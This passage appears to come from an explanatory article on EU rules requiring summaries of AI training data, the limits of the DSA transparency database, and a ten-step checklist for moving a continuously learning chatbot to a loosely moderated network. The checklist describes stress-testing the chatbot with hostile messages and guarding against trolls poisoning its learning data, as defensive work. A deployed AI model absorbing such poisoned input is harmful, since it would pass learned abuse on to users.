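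The July version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed "social media posts" among the sources. The August version, which the company published under the name SpacexAI (2026), specifies posts on X, discloses training on users' interactions with Grok, and states that the model is "continuously refined on new data". A buyer can conclude that X's moderation probably affected what Grok learned, but can't tell which posts X had removed or promoted, or how much of the text came from X. *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* notes that the template's largest size category, more than 10 trillion tokens, has no upper limit.

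The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026 and can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Many summaries are missing or vague. Earlier in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries it graded mostly a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, so buyers have the least information about the models most likely to have learned from state-censored text.

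Better compliance wouldn't fill the gap. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed the grading method, which uses 242 checks based on the template. Apertus, a Swiss family of models, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but a summary can score that well without any information about platforms' moderation. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue that data transparency rules for AI often fall short of their aims.

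The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when restricting their posts or accounts, and large platforms submit these statements to the EU's public database. A buyer who knew which platform a chatbot had learned on, and when, could look up how often that platform reported removing hate speech in those months. But the database doesn't contain the removed text or count the abusive posts that stayed up, and some of its records are unreliable. It also covers only services offered in the EU, so it would not show what WeChat blocks in China.

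A buyer would learn more by asking the developer which platforms the chatbot learned on, how old the posts were when the developer copied them, and how the chatbot did in tests with hostile messages. The buyer can also run such tests without knowing anything about the training data.

### A checklist for moving to a looser platform

Suppose a companion chatbot has spent two years on a strictly moderated messaging app, learning through a shared reply database and daily weight updates. Its developer plans to move it to a loosely moderated network and expects 10,000 messages a day there, 2% of them hostile. These numbers are invented to illustrate how long each step might take.

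1. Save the weights, the database and the memories, and check that the saved copy runs.

2. Measure the old filter while the chatbot is still behind it. Send test messages, ask the platform how many messages it blocked or removed, and list the kinds of message that have never reached the chatbot.

3. Copy 1,000 posts from the new network as they appear, and have people sort them by type. About 20 should be hostile, which is enough to reveal common kinds of abuse but too few for a proper test. Have testers write more of each kind, along with kinds that the sample may have missed.

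4. Choose a limit before testing, such as bad replies to no more than 1% of hostile messages. Then test the chatbot with learning switched off. If it gives no bad replies to 300 varied hostile messages, its true rate on such messages is probably below 1%, because a chatbot with a rate of exactly 1% would pass only about one time in 20. If it exceeds the limit, it needs more safety training before it moves.

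5. Run the developer's filters on the 1,000 posts and read both what they remove and what they keep. Filters that worked on the old platform may miss most of the abuse on the new one.

6. Open the chatbot to 5% of the expected users, with every form of learning still off. It will receive about 500 messages a day, ten of them hostile, so it will take a month to collect 300 real hostile messages. They may be less varied than the testers' messages if users copy one another.

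7. Train a separate copy on that month's filtered messages and compare it with the original release. If the copy behaves worse, fix the filter or the training method before any user meets the new version.

8. Switch on one form of learning at a time, starting with the database. Require human approval and a week's delay, and limit each user to one new example a day. A group of 50 trolls could then submit at most 50 examples a day, few enough for a reviewer to read.

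9. Decide in advance who can stop the learning and when they must do so, for example if hostile messages rise from 2% to 5% of the total in one day. If the chatbot has already learned something harmful, restore a saved copy, because switching off learning won't remove it.

10. Repeat steps 3 and 4 every two weeks, and immediately if the network announces new rules.
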